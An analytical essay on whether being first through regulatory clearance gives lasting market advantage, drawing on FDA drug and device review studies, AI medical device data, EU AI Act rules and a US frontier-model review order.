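# Early regulatory clearance and incumbent advantage in AI markets

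## Clearance, incumbents and what counts as an advantage

In some markets, companies need regulatory clearance before they can sell a product. In the United States, for example, no company may market a new prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Some AI products now face similar requirements, from software that reads medical scans to the most capable general-purpose models. Clearance takes time and money, and economists who study regulation have long asked whether being first through a long official process protects a company from later rivals.

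Clearance is any official decision or required assessment that lets a company sell or release a product. The pioneer is the first company to win clearance for a given kind of product, and a follower is a company that wins it later. The head start is the time between the pioneer's clearance and the first follower's. An incumbent is any company already selling when a rival tries to enter, whether or not it went through clearance. Whether early clearance gives a company an advantage matters for prices and choice. It also matters for safety, because the prospect of a protected market might lead a company to test its product more carefully, or to hurry.

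### The forms clearance takes

The longest record comes from premarket review of medical devices. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page lists AI devices that have met the agency's requirements for sale, and The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) put the total at 1,614 in September 2026. Most makers used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,376 devices on that route among the 1,430 with a decision by the end of 2025. Another 37 took the De Novo route, for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate, and 17 went through premarket approval, the most demanding of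 the three.

In the European Union, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system will have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets EU requirements, before selling it. The provider either does the assessment itself or hands it to a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to do it. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the high-risk rules start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for those inside other products, so the requirement does not apply to any provider yet.

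A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. A firm inside can learn how the regulator responds to its product while others wait, though admission is not a licence to sell to everyone.

The United States government also reviews frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, before wide release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A clause in the order rules out reading it as mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it amounts to licensing anyway,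 since the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models ten days after the order. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the government had still not published the framework in mid-October and that outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

### First, large or exempt

When a company that sold its product early is still doing well years later, people tend to credit its being first. They reason that customers bought from it when there were no alternatives and then stayed. Two other possible explanations have nothing to do with the order in which companies entered the market.

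One advantage is size. Much of the cost of getting through an official process is fixed, so a company with more sales can spread it more thinly. A large firm can afford a compliance team, while a small one has to hire consultants or build the skill from scratch, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). EU legislators have tried to offset this by giving small firms priority access to AI sandboxes. In 2026 they extended that help to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business threshold, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

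The other is exemption from new rules, known as grandfathering, which lawmakers often grant to products already on sale, for a time or for good. Under the EU's AI Act (Springlex, 2024), the high-risk rules apply to a system sold before they take effect only if its provider later changes its design significantly. Legislators wanted to avoid disrupting the market, but any such clause raises the relative costs of new entrants, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

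A hypothetical market shows how each would look in data. Four companies sell equally good software for sorting insurance claims. At the start of year 1, a new law requires every new seller to pass a review that costs $2 million.

| Company | Yearly sales when the law began | On sale since | Cost of review | Cost as share of yearly sales | Market share in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood | $10 million | before the law | none | 0% | 30% |
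| Birch | $10 million | year 1 | $2 million | 20% | 30% |
| Alder | $200 million | year 2 | $2 million | 1% | 25% |
| Cedar | $10 million | year 2 | $2 million | 20% | 15% |

Birch and Cedar are the same size and paid the same fee. They differ only in when they entered the market, so the 15-point gap in their market shares is an order-of-entry effect, the difference in share associated with entering earlier or later. Alder and Cedar entered at the same time, and the 10-point gap between them comes from size. The review cost Alder 1% of a year's sales and Cedar 20%, which left Cedar with less to spend on finding customers.

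Dogwood is harder to read. It has the same share as Birch, and its exemption appears in the accounts, as $2 million it never spent. But it was also on sale before anyone else, so its 30% mixes exemption with plain early arrival. One way to pull them apart is to wait until Dogwood redesigns its product and has to pay for the review. If it then raises its price or loses customers, the exemption was doing some of the work. (It may also decide never to redesign, and a product that stands still for years is a clue of its own.)

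An analyst who had only the market shares and the dates would wrongly conclude that early clearance is worth 10 percentage points, because the two earliest companies average 30% and the two latest average 20%. But Dogwood never went through clearance, and Alder's size raises the later group's average. In real markets, size can easily distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, observes that firms with more capital often enter a market niche sooner. When they do, an advantage of size looks like an advantage of being first.

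Lee and Youn sorted the 576 manufacturers on the FDA's list by type and found that 474 start-ups held 64.9% of the authorisations, while 70 large incumbents held 26.9%. The review has therefore not kept small firms out, but the incumbents averaged about five and a half authorisations each and the start-ups about two. The list omits firms that gave up before authorisation and gives no sales figures for those that obtained it.

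### Why an advantage does not prove capture

The best-known explanation for regulation that favours incumbents is regulatory capture, in which the incumbents arranged it themselves. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. In his account, an industry can seek four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or help complementary products, and support for price fixing. Control over entry is more attractive than cash because it keeps the gains with existing firms, whereas cash draws in new firms that take a share. Stigler's examples of entry control included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938,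 and trucking, where the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while more than 5,000 applications a year came in.

Requiring review before sale gives a regulator control over who enters the market, so some suspicion that it favors incumbents is reasonable. Stigler went further and advised inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects, so that if incumbents gain from a rule, we should conclude it was made for them. Carpenter objects that this inference fails in many settings, because in his model a regulator that companies have no influence over still approves established firms' products sooner.

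Stigler's evidence has the same weakness. He compared the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found them looser where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads hauled freight over longer distances, on which trucks competed with them less. He attributed this to lobbying by farmers and railroads. Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on later work by Carpenter, offer another explanation for the railroad result. Thinly populated states have long rail hauls, and heavy trucks put fewer people at risk there, so the data fit both explanations. Political favour also doesn't always go to the largest firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%.

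A milder version of Stigler's view, which the economist Sam Peltzman has defended, survives these objections better. As described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), this version holds that a rule can do good on balance and still damage competition. Established firms can bear the cost of proving to the FDA that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out of the market. Companies may even come to like a rule they never asked for. Carpenter quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi as saying that large firms stopped pressing for changes to the US workplace standard for cotton dust once they had paid to comply, presumably because newcomers would now face the same expense.

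Evidence for capture therefore has to come from something other than the advantage itself, such as who lobbied for the rule, or a provision that keeps rivals out and does nothing for safety. For the American review of frontier models, the signs are mixed. The executive order has officials design the framework together with AI developers, which fits Stigler's theory of capture. But an earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials pushed to cut that to 14. Companies that wanted the wait as a barrier to rivals would be unlikely to ask for a shorter one.

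### What would count as lasting

While a head start lasts, the pioneer outsells companies that are not allowed to sell, so its lead in that period does not show that it is protected from competition. The advantage is lasting if something remains after followers have won clearance and had a fair chance to compete, such as a larger market share for a product no better than theirs, a higher price that customers keep paying, or a cost of entry that is higher for followers than it was for the pioneer. In the invented market, Birch's lead over Cedar would be weak evidence of a lasting advantage in year 2, but it is much stronger evidence in year 5. Had the two drawn level by then, the head start would have been worth only a year or so of extra sales. Entry can also cost followers less than it cost the pioneer, if they can build on what the pioneer had to prove, and then going first is partly a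 burden.

The effect of a review also depends on how long the product sells. A successful drug can stay on the market for a decade or more, while developers replace their leading AI models within months. The signed executive order settled on a 30-day review, BGR notes. That is less than 1% of ten years of drug sales, but a sixth of the time for a model that remains its maker's best for six months. The 90 days in the earlier draft would have been half. A developer gains an advantage from the review only when its rival has to wait and it does not.

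A lead in AI may outlast the model that won it, because customers may have built their work around the supplier. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) bases its account of AI markets on switching costs. In its account, when leaving a supplier is expensive, the supplier gains power over its existing customers, and companies spend heavily to win customers early and profit from them later. If that is right, a few weeks alone on the market could matter for years, provided that customers commit in those weeks. If customers can move to a better model in an afternoon, the company gains only the sales it makes during those weeks.

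### Other barriers in AI markets

Even a lasting gap may have nothing to do with clearance. Training an advanced model requires a large upfront investment in computing power, data and expertise, while serving each additional customer costs little. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that this cost structure favours large firms by itself, and that their advantage grows as more users generate more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. A company that led for these reasons would look much like one that a regulator had sheltered. The essay also argues that cheap cloud access to powerful AI works in the opposite direction by helping small firms. It cites Medvi, a telehealth start-up reportedly on track for about $1.8 billion in yearly revenue with two employees, but treats it as exceptional.

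Distribution, the route by which a product reaches its users, can also be an advantage. Some companies sell access to their models and also sell products built on them, which gives them a reason to serve competing products worse. Economists call this vertical foreclosure. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) uses a calibrated formal model and finds that the conditions for foreclosure are strongest at Google and OpenAI. At Anthropic, it finds the risk in coding tools, where Claude Code competes with outside products that run on the same Anthropic models. These results describe an incentive more than proven conduct.

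In medical AI, radiology accounts for 93% of large incumbents' authorisations in Lee and Youn's count, compared with 72% of start-ups'. Lee and Youn suggest this is because makers of imaging equipment add AI software to strengthen hardware they already sell. A hospital that owns a company's scanner may well choose that company's software even if a competitor's was cleared first.

Timing can help to separate these effects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already led in frontier models before the executive order of June 2026, so the review cannot have created their lead. The review might still widen or preserve that lead, and any estimate of its effect has to start from the lead they had in May.

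## Why some applicants are reviewed faster than others

A company can gain an advantage before it has sold anything if the regulator decides on its application sooner than on a rival's. Researchers have measured FDA review times closely for drugs and high-risk medical devices. Companies that enter a drug market early get somewhat quicker decisions than those that come later, but in high-risk devices the pioneer waits longest.

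### A regulator that learns while it waits

The drug pattern looks like favouritism. Carpenter built a mathematical model to show that it can arise without any. The regulator in the model has to choose when to approve a new product. It already knows how well the product works, and it learns how dangerous the product is from tests, in which harm builds up according to this equation:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

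Here t is the time since the review began, and X(t) is the total harm the regulator has seen by then. The product's true danger, μ (mu), is the number of people it harms per unit of time. With perfect tests, X would rise in a straight line with slope μ, and the regulator could measure the danger almost at once. But patients in trials get better or worse for many reasons, so the equation adds noise. z(t) is a random number drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance of t, and σ (sigma) sets the strength of the noise. The true signal grows in proportion to time, while the typical size of the noise grows only with the square root of time, so the regulator can estimate the danger more accurately by waiting.

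An invented example shows how the regulator learns about a product during review. Suppose new products harm 10 people a month on average, with a variance of 4 between products, so that most harm between 6 and 14. Suppose also that σ², the variance in one product's monthly harm, is 24. In the first six months of a review, the regulator sees 36 people harmed, or 6 a month. Six months is too short a test to rely on that figure alone, so the regulator takes a weighted average of the observed 6 and the expected 10. The weight on the expected rate is 1 divided by the variance between products, and the weight on the observed rate is t/σ², where t is the number of months under review. At six months both weights are 0.25 and the estimate is 8. If harm continues at the same rate, by month 18 the observed rate has three times the weight of the expected rate, and the estimate falls to 7. The variance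 of the estimate, which Carpenter writes as S(t), falls from 2 at six months to 1 at eighteen.

A regulator can recall a harmful product, but the recall only confirms to the public that approving it was a mistake. Carpenter therefore treats the damage to the regulator's reputation as permanent. The FDA's reputation for catching dangerous drugs still brings it public support and some protection from political attack. Its refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, helped it win wider powers in 1962.

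Patients who need a product will press the agency and the politicians above it for approval. Without that pressure, a regulator could protect its reputation by never approving anything. Carpenter represents the whole gain from approving as one number, A. The harm the product will do in every later period adds up to μ/δ when the regulator discounts the future at a rate δ (delta). If the regulator knew μ exactly, it would approve whenever A was bigger than μ/δ, or equivalently whenever μ was below δA.

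Since it never does know μ exactly, it sets a stricter bar. It approves at the moment when its estimate of the danger falls to

η(t) = δA − (S(t)² / 2σ²) × F″

where F is the value of keeping the file open and F″ measures how sharply that value curves as the estimate changes. Everything after the minus sign is the value of waiting for more data. As S(t) shrinks, the value of waiting shrinks with it, and the bar rises towards δA.

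If δA is 8.5 for the invented product, a simple comparison of costs and benefits would favour approval at six months, when the estimate is 8. But there is still about a 36% chance that the true danger is above 8.5, and the regulator can't undo a bad approval, so it may well wait. By month 18 that chance is down to about 7%, and another month of data is worth much less. Products almost never win approval right at the start of a review, because that is when new data are worth most, and some never reach the bar. The FDA worked in roughly this way when Carpenter wrote. It called an application "not approvable" rather than rejecting the drug for good, and let the company come back with more data.

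### Why familiar companies wait less

Carpenter then supposes that companies differ in how carefully they make things, so each adds its own hidden amount to the danger of everything it produces. The regulator cannot see this amount directly, but it learns about it from every product the company submits. After twenty applications, it has a fair idea of the amount. It has no past applications from a newcomer to learn from, so it starts reviewing a newcomer's product with more uncertainty.

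When the regulator is more uncertain about a product, waiting is more valuable, and the estimated danger must fall to a lower threshold before approval. The regulator is less uncertain about a familiar company's products, so their threshold is closer to δA from the first day and they can reach it sooner. Large companies submit more products, so they become familiar faster.

Being familiar to the regulator can help even a company whose safety record is below average. A poor record raises the regulator's starting estimate of harm, say from 10 people a month to 10.5. That handicap fades as data on the product come in, and in the example above, three quarters of it is gone by month 18. Meanwhile, the regulator is more certain of its estimate for a familiar company. Carpenter proves that if the record is only somewhat bad and the decision comes early enough, the familiar company's product is approved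 before an unknown company's product with identical test results. In a long review, the benefit of being known fades faster than the handicap, so the bad record outweighs it.

Familiarity can also work against a company. When the regulator thinks it understands a company, an unusually safe product from that company shifts the regulator's estimate less than the same product from an unfamiliar company would. Carpenter's result holds only if the higher bar for unfamiliar companies outweighs this effect, and whether it does at a real agency is an empirical question.

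In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) studied 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs included drugs that the agency had not approved, which increased the estimated advantage of large companies in approval speed. Familiarity accounted for 30–55% of that advantage. Using companies' lobbying budgets, they found no consistent evidence that political influence sped up approval. The advantage may not be permanent, since they cite later work by the economist Mary Olson in which it had disappeared in more recent years.

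### Why early products in a niche wait less

The other result comes from A, the gain from approving. Carpenter assumes that people press a regulator hardest when they have no treatment at all. Once they have a drug that works tolerably, they stop, even if a better or cheaper one is waiting for review. The gain from approving a drug for a disease is then

A = L × ψ × γ × (share of patients not cured by earlier drugs) × (allowance for drugs still to come)

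where L is the number of people with the disease, ψ (psi) is the number of people who will lobby for each patient, and γ (gamma) is the fraction of patients the drug cures.

Leaving aside lobbying and future drugs, suppose a disease has 100,000 patients. Drug P arrives first and cures half of them, so approving it helps 50,000 people. Drug Q arrives later and cures 60%, but only 50,000 patients remain, so it helps 30,000. Although Q is the better drug, the regulator gains less by approving it. The regulator will therefore want a lower estimate of danger before approving Q, and getting that estimate takes time. Q would have to cure all the remaining patients to get a decision as quickly as P.

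A later drug is reviewed faster than an earlier one if it is a big enough improvement. If drug P cured 10% of patients and drug Q cured 90%, approving Q would help 81,000 people, compared with 10,000 for P. With smaller improvements, the early drug keeps its advantage. Carpenter shows that when drugs for a disease are equally good on average, each new drug has a longer expected wait than the one before, and the wait increases most between the first drug and the second. When drugs improve by smaller and smaller steps, at least one early drug still gets a faster review than every drug after it.

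The argument here depends heavily on the assumption about patients, which Carpenter defends with the history of AIDS drugs, where patients blamed the regulator for delay and the company for cost. Protesters swamped the FDA's headquarters while the agency was reviewing ddI, an early AIDS drug. When they were angry about the price of AZT, which was already on sale, they chained themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, and the manufacturer cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues add that political pressure for AIDS drugs fell away after AZT won approval in 1987, and that later and arguably better drugs waited longer, at least until 1992.

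Both results would occur even without industry capture of the regulator, because the company that made a product affects the calculation only through what the regulator has learned about its safety. When Carpenter adds company influence to the model, the advantage of early entry grows, so the two explanations can be true together. They can be told apart by looking at what the advantage varies with. If it comes from familiarity, the benefit of being large should shrink or vanish once the analyst accounts for how many applications a company has made. If it comes from patients, early entry should bring the largest advantage for diseases whose sufferers are well organised.

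### The test on American drugs

*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues, 2010) tests the claim about early entry on FDA data. It covers 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and that the FDA later approved, and compares each drug's review time with its order of entry for its disease. Later entrants took longer to review, both over the whole period and in many smaller samples. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order was associated with 3.6 more months of expected review time. Using the logarithm means that a move from first to second counts as much as a move from fifth to tenth, which fits a theory in which the early places matter most.

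The strength of the pattern varied a great deal with characteristics of the disease and hardly at all with characteristics of the company. This is much more consistent with pressure from patients than with regulatory capture. The pattern also seems to have grown steeper after the 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs effective, while the 1992 law that introduced user fees for drug reviews left it unchanged.

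This is good evidence, but companies may have had more influence than it suggests. Some patient groups have ties to drug companies, although Carpenter says the vast majority do not. Large companies may also be better at choosing diseases whose sufferers are well organised, in which case pressure from patients helps the same companies that capture theory predicts will win. The 2010 sample also leaves out drugs that never won approval, which made a difference in the earlier study.

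### Devices show the opposite

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that pioneers in high-risk medical devices spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in review than followers. An earlier version, a chapter of Stern's dissertation *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), describes the data. They cover 847 devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007. The devices fell into 249 product codes, which the FDA assigns by design and purpose. All the devices went through premarket approval, so pioneers and followers faced the same legal test.

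For comparison, Stern ran the same analysis on 693 drugs from the same years and found the familiar pattern, in which each later place in the order of entry added about 2% to review time. For devices, each later place cut review time by about 1%. This relationship disappeared when Stern dropped the first device in every product code, so the pioneer bears nearly all of the extra delay. Stern roughly estimates that a delay that long costs a company more than 7% of what it spends developing the device.

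In Stern's study of heart and circulation devices, the first device in a new FDA product code waited longer for approval even when reviewers already knew the technology. Stern could separate the effect of being first from the effect of new technology because the FDA sometimes opens a new code for a modest change in design. The agency approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in the mid-1980s. From 1997 it gave some later models a code of their own because, for example, they ran two electrodes into the heart instead of one. Reviewers knew the technology well by then. Across eight such families of device, being first in a code added between 5.3 and 7.2 months, even after Stern accounted for whether the technology itself was new. New technology had no statistically significant effect of its own.

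Review times depended on whether anyone knew what a good application looked like. Stern compared reviews before and after the FDA published formal guidelines for nine product codes, covering stents, heart valves and catheters that destroy small areas of heart tissue. After matching these devices with similar ones that had no guidelines, Stern found that reviews became about 6.1 months (41%) shorter.

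That figure is probably the least reliable in the study, and I would trust its direction more than its size. Only 15 applications came after the guidelines, and the FDA chose which devices to write them for. Stern also ended the main sample at 2007 to avoid counting only the fastest of the recent approvals, but all four guideline documents date from 2008 or 2010. Slow applications from those later years may not have reached a decision in time to be counted, which would make the guidelines look more effective than they were.

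The cost of going first seems to have deterred small companies. Stern classed makers of heart devices as financially constrained if they were privately held, had revenues of no more than $500 million a year and did not belong to a larger company. These companies made up 7–17% of pioneers and 14–23% of followers, depending on how strictly the definition is applied. The samples are small and the difference is only marginally significant under two of the three definitions, but the share was higher among followers under all three.

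### What a quicker second review does to a head start

Suppose a company files for a new kind of device, and a rival files for a similar one 12 months later. If the two reviews take equally long, the pioneer has the market to itself for 12 months. If the follower's review is 7.2 months shorter, as in Stern's data, that period falls to 4.8 months.

| Follower's review compared with the pioneer's | Head start if the follower files 12 months later |
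|---|---|
| Same length | 12.0 months |
| 7.2 months shorter (Stern's main estimate for devices) | 4.8 months |
| 5.7 months shorter (Stern's estimate from all 847 devices) | 6.3 months |
| About a week longer (drugs) | 12.3 months |

The last row uses Stern's reading of the 2010 drug study, in which going from first to second place in the queue adds just over a week. A delay of months builds up only over several places.

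Stern's figure of 7.2 months may overstate how much faster the rival in this example would be reviewed. It compares the pioneer with the first company that filed after the pioneer had won approval, when everyone could see what the FDA had accepted. The first device in a code spent 21.5 months in review on average, so a rival filing at month 12 would usually apply while the pioneer's case was still open and would have less to copy. Its review would probably be shorter than the pioneer's, but by less than 7.2 months.

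Head starts in Stern's data were far longer than in the example. The pioneer was alone on the market for an average of 3.8 years, or 2.8 years for heart devices. If the follower's review was some months quicker, the typical follower must have filed more than four years after the pioneer. Most of the head start therefore came from how long rivals took to develop a device and apply. The pioneer's extra review time was equivalent to about 16% of its time alone on the market, a real loss but a small part of the head start.

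### Settled and unsettled tests

Carpenter's model and Stern's results are easier to reconcile than they look. In the equation for X(t), the regulator does not know how dangerous the product is, but it can find out from a stream of test results that it knows how to interpret. That is a fair description of drug review. The FDA has reviewed drug safety since 1938, and companies usually run three phases of trials. Patients take nearly all drugs in one of a few ways, such as by mouth or injection, so a trial of one drug is a good guide to the next.

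The FDA has regulated medical devices only since 1976, and they range from breast implants to pacemakers. The rules accept several kinds of study, and whether a device works can depend on how the surgeon implants it. So the pioneer and the agency often have to settle what would count as proof during the review. Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts, believed in 2002 that it was close to approval, but the FDA asked for a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

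Stern's model keeps Carpenter's regulator, which prefers to approve early products quickly, and adds a delay that falls on the earliest applicants while the rules are unclear. This delay is small for drugs, so the regulator's preference is still visible, but large enough for high-risk devices to obscure it. The finding on guidelines supports this account, since publishing the criteria removes the uncertainty without changing the product. But drugs and devices differ in other ways too. In Stern's data, 44% of drugs got priority review, compared with 10% of devices, which suggests that there was less urgency about devices.

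### Where AI devices fall

For AI devices, the closest comparison is between the De Novo and 510(k) routes. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports review times for 952 AI devices up to 2024. The median was 134 days for a 510(k) and 264 days for a De Novo request, so a first-of-a-kind product waited a little over four months longer. For products authorised in 2024, the gap was just over seven months, at 151 days against 372, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

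These numbers don't show how much being first slows review as cleanly as Stern's do. Stern compared companies that faced the same legal test, whereas De Novo applicants face a different one from 510(k) applicants. The 510(k) group also includes companies updating their own products. Review times also vary widely around the averages. In *Beyond the 510(k)*, which covers De Novo requests for devices of all kinds, decisions took from less than a month to more than 30 months, and some of Apple's requests were among the fastest. Later devices do use the path a pioneer opens, though. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants for AI devices created product codes under which 181 later devices won 510(k) clearance.

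Most AI devices already on sale are more like drugs in that the agency has seen so many of them. Radiology accounts for 723 of the 952 devices in Zapotoczny and colleagues' data, and its median review took 127 days. Clinical chemistry and pathology, with eight devices each, had medians of 285 and 260 days. But the median for the 14 gastroenterology and urology devices was only 129 days, and radiology devices may simply be easier to test. Familiarity could also help the big manufacturers. Six companies held nearly a quarter of the devices, while 228 of the 372 applicants had just one, and in Carpenter's model the six would expect quicker decisions.

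The review advantage of early drugs is less likely to carry over to AI devices. It depends on patients who campaign for a first treatment and then stop, and patients seem unlikely to campaign for software that sorts chest scans. Carpenter also shows that the advantage weakens when new products arrive quickly, because the regulator expects another one soon. Alshahrani counted 335 authorisations of AI devices in 2025, up from 18 in 2016.

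The tests for products built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are still unsettled. Zapotoczny and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the FDA had authorised no such devices and had published no expectations specific to them. These models are hard to test because their answers can change with the wording of a question and developers update them often. The first company to get one authorised will probably have to work out with the agency what a good test is, and its rivals will be able to copy that test.

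For such cases, Stern advises the FDA to write its criteria earlier, if possible before the pioneer applies. The agency has tended to write them afterward. Companies began submitting drug-coated stents in 2002, and the FDA published its guidelines for them in 2008, after it had approved four.

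## How much market share the first approved product keeps

The pioneers in Stern's study of high-risk devices had no competitors for 3.8 years on average, which gave them time to win customers who might stay after rivals arrived. Economists have mostly used drug markets to study how many customers stay, and their estimates of the pioneer's advantage range from 6 to 23 percentage points of market share. There is less evidence on medical AI, and it comes mainly from insurance claims and the record of one company, Heartflow, which won clearance for its first product in 2014.

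### How a head start becomes a lasting share

Doctors tend to keep prescribing what they know. Yan (2018) argues in *Order of Entry Effect and Effects of Drug Relabeling in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a doctoral dissertation at Emory University, that learning a new drug takes effort, and that doctors hesitate to prescribe an unfamiliar one even when the information about it is public. This effort is a switching cost, since a cardiologist who has spent three years learning the doses and side effects of the first drug in a class has to start again with the second. Patients who are doing well on the first drug also have little reason to switch, so the second drug competes mostly for new patients.

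Hospitals also face switching costs. To use diagnostic software, a hospital has to sign a contract, connect the software to its scanners and patient records, and train its staff. A rival's product has to be enough better to justify repeating this work.

Published evidence and insurance can also favour the pioneer. Once a product is on sale, researchers can study it in ordinary practice. Medical societies draw on those studies when they write treatment guidelines, and insurers look at the guidelines when they decide what to pay for. American hospitals also can't easily charge insurers for a new kind of service until the American Medical Association creates a billing code for it. The pioneer usually has to gather the evidence for the guidelines, coverage and code, but competitors sometimes benefit too, because a study of one product may persuade doctors that the whole category works.

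### What the drug studies found

Cha and Yu (2014), in *Pharma's first-to-market advantage*, analysed 492 drug launches from 1986 to 2012 for the consulting firm McKinsey. The launches fell into 131 classes of similar drugs that compete with one another. The study included only drugs that sold more than $100 million a year and had at least one competitor while under patent. Cha and Yu compared each drug's share of its class's sales in the tenth year after the first launch with an equal split, which would be 25% each in a class of four drugs.

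The first drug averaged 40% of sales, 6 points more than an equal split, and the second averaged 33%. The second to fifth drugs fell 1 to 3 points short of an equal split, so the fifth did hardly worse than the second by that measure. The first drug led the market in fewer than half of the drug classes.

The advantage of being first varied widely around that average. Large drug companies that were first to market gained more than 10 percentage points, but smaller pioneers did worse than an equal split. A lead of a year or less over the second drug made no difference, while a lead of three years or more gave a substantial advantage. Pioneers also did better with drugs prescribed by a small number of specialists than with drugs for general practice, where a follower has more doctors left to win over. The largest advantage, 13 points, went to pioneers that got their drug approved for further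 uses faster than later entrants did in the first five years, so it can't be attributed to the original approval alone.

Yan used American data from 1997 to 2011 and found a much larger effect. Over the first five years, pioneers' market share was about 23 percentage points higher than followers'. Followers that arrived within two years of the pioneer did not do significantly worse, but after two years the penalty grew with further delay. The ranking stayed the same when Yan subtracted advertising and promotion costs from sales.

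Some evidence suggests that market position can last even longer. In *Entry time effects and follow-on drug competition*, Andrade, Sermet and Pichetti studied modest variations on earlier drugs in France between 2001 and 2007. The first variation to arrive kept a larger market share for a long time, and the arrival of cheap generic copies did not seem to change the ranking.

The time a pioneer has to itself has been getting shorter. Mezher (2015), in *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals*, reports on a Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development study of 40 drug classes whose first drug was approved between 1998 and 2011. The median wait for a second drug was 2.7 years over the whole period and 2.3 years for classes that opened from 2005 onward. In nearly three quarters of those newer classes, at least one rival was already in phase III trials, the last stage before a company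 applies for approval, when the pioneer was approved. So most rivals were developing their drugs at the same time as the pioneer and finished a little later. The typical second drug still arrives just after the two-year window in which followers in Yan's study escaped a penalty.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Much of the gap between 6 points and 23 comes from the baseline each study used. Cha and Yu compared the pioneer's share with an equal split of the market, while Yan compared it with followers' shares. Cha and Yu's pioneers held 40% of sales, which left about 60% of each class for followers. The 361 followers averaged roughly 22% each, so the pioneer's lead by Yan's comparison was about 18 points. Part of that lead reflects crowding, because classes with many drugs contribute many followers with small shares.

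The measured advantage also depends on which years a study covers. In a hypothetical class of two equally good drugs, the second arrives after two and a half years and the two then split the market evenly. Over the first five years, the pioneer averages 75% of the market, while the follower averages 50% over the time it is on sale. The measured advantage would be 25 points, even though the two drugs had equal shares once both were on sale. If the follower arrived after one year, the measured advantage would be only 10 points. Some of Yan's 23 points could have arisen this way, and so could some of the benefit of following quickly. Most of this distortion has gone by the tenth year, so Cha and Yu's smaller figure is the better guide to the lasting advantage.

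The study does not adjust for drug quality, and a company that expects to be late has a strong reason to launch only if its drug is better. If so, some followers caught up because their drugs were better, and the figure understates the advantage of being first among equally good drugs. The study also excludes every drug with sales under $100 million a year, which removes both pioneers and followers that failed, and it is hard to say which omission matters more.

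Cha and Yu also report that the advantage doubled, from 5 points for launches up to 2000 to 10 points for later ones, which is odd if head starts were shrinking. They suggest that drugs closely resembling existing ones had become harder to sell. But their article appeared in September 2014, when no class that opened after 2004 could have reached its tenth year. The later figure must be based either on classes from only a few years or on forecasts, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

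### A formula for the follower's share

Régnier and Ridley (2015), in *Forecasting Market Share in the United States Pharmaceutical Market*, dealt with quality by choosing drugs that were hardly better than what was already on sale. They relied on the FDA's decision about whether a drug deserved priority review and on the ratings of a French government committee. That left 50 drugs that the FDA approved between 1988 and 2009, all of them followers: 29 were second in their class, 13 third and 8 fourth. For each one they took the peak share, meaning the highest monthly share of prescriptions it reached in its first four years, and fitted this equation:

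peak share = 0.23 + 0.46P − 0.18C − 0.23D − 0.009T + 0.007TC + 0.01TD − 0.06N

P is the drug's share of all promotional spending in its market during its first year. C is 1 for a third entrant and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 for a fourth entrant and 0 otherwise. T is the number of quarters since the previous drug's launch, capped at 14. N is 1 if the drug came second and a third one arrived within four years.

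Suppose a drug comes second, two years after the pioneer, and a third drug follows later. The average second entrant in the sample paid for 53% of promotion, so P is 0.53. T is 8, and both C and D are 0. The peak share is 0.23 + 0.244 − 0.072 − 0.06, or about 34%. Had the drug launched at almost the same time as the pioneer, the third term would disappear and the peak share would be 41%, 7 points higher. To make up that difference through promotion, the drug would have had to raise its share of spending from 53% to about 69%.

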